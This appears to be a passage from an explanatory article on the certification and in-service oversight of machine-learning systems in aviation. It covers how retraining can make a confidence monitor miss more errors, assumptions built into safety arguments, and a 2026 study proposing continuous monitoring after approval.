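Retraining a model to fail less often can make the system more dangerous. In an invented variation on the earlier example, the model fails once in 1,000 uses, and a monitor that watches its confidence scores misses one wrong answer in 100. After retraining, the model fails once in 1,250 uses but gives high scores to more of its wrong answers, so the monitor misses one in ten. Undetected failures rise from one in 100,000 uses to one in 12,500. The team responsible for the model would see an improvement, and the monitor would have become less effective without its team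 changing anything.

Dong and colleagues treat reliability as dependent on how people use a system, so it can also change while the software stays the same. If an airline moves its aircraft from clear desert airports to snowy ones, the old reliability estimate no longer applies. The airline may not know that the safety argument assumed clear weather, and the manufacturer may not know about the new routes.

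Someone therefore has to be responsible for each assumption and know which changes affect it. After retraining, engineers should repeat the tests of the model and monitor together, even if the new model performs better when tested alone. EASA's objectives on recording data in service and setting thresholds for design assumptions provide part of what they need. Asaadi and colleagues intend their measurements to contribute to a dynamic assurance case, which engineers keep updating during operation.

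*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) argues that no single organisation fully controls or understands an autonomous system in service. It advises organisations to accept that some failures will occur and to agree in advance how to respond to and learn from them. Approval in aviation normally depends on preventing the worst failures, so this approach can supplement the original safety argument but not replace it.

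### Oversight after approval

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, combines a review of standards with interviews about the period after approval. The six interviewees included an avionics engineer, a certification specialist and a machine-learning engineer. They stressed the lack of oversight after deployment and considered continuous monitoring essential. One proposed a permanent "assurance auditor", and another advised starting with models that do not learn in service.

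According to the study's review, frameworks such as the W-shaped process typically stop at deployment, and without explicit guidance, developers could retrain and redeploy a model without sufficient oversight.

Six people chosen through professional networks can identify a problem but can't show how widespread it is. "Absence" is also too strong for Europe, where EASA's guidance covers data recording and design assumptions in service, and manufacturers already need approval to change a certified aircraft's design. A narrower but still important gap remains because the approval process covers changes the manufacturer makes, while smoke, new routes and new pilot habits can undermine the safety argument even when the design stays the same.

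The study proposes monitoring at three levels. For the landing aid, engineers would watch the detector's performance and input data for signs of drift. At the system level, people could intervene when the system behaved unexpectedly. Across the fleet, the manufacturer would look for trends, such as more false warnings at airports with smoke, and use them to trigger retraining, a design change or a report to the regulator. The framework is conceptual, and the study leaves trials in real certification projects and numerical criteria for model performance and robustness to later research.
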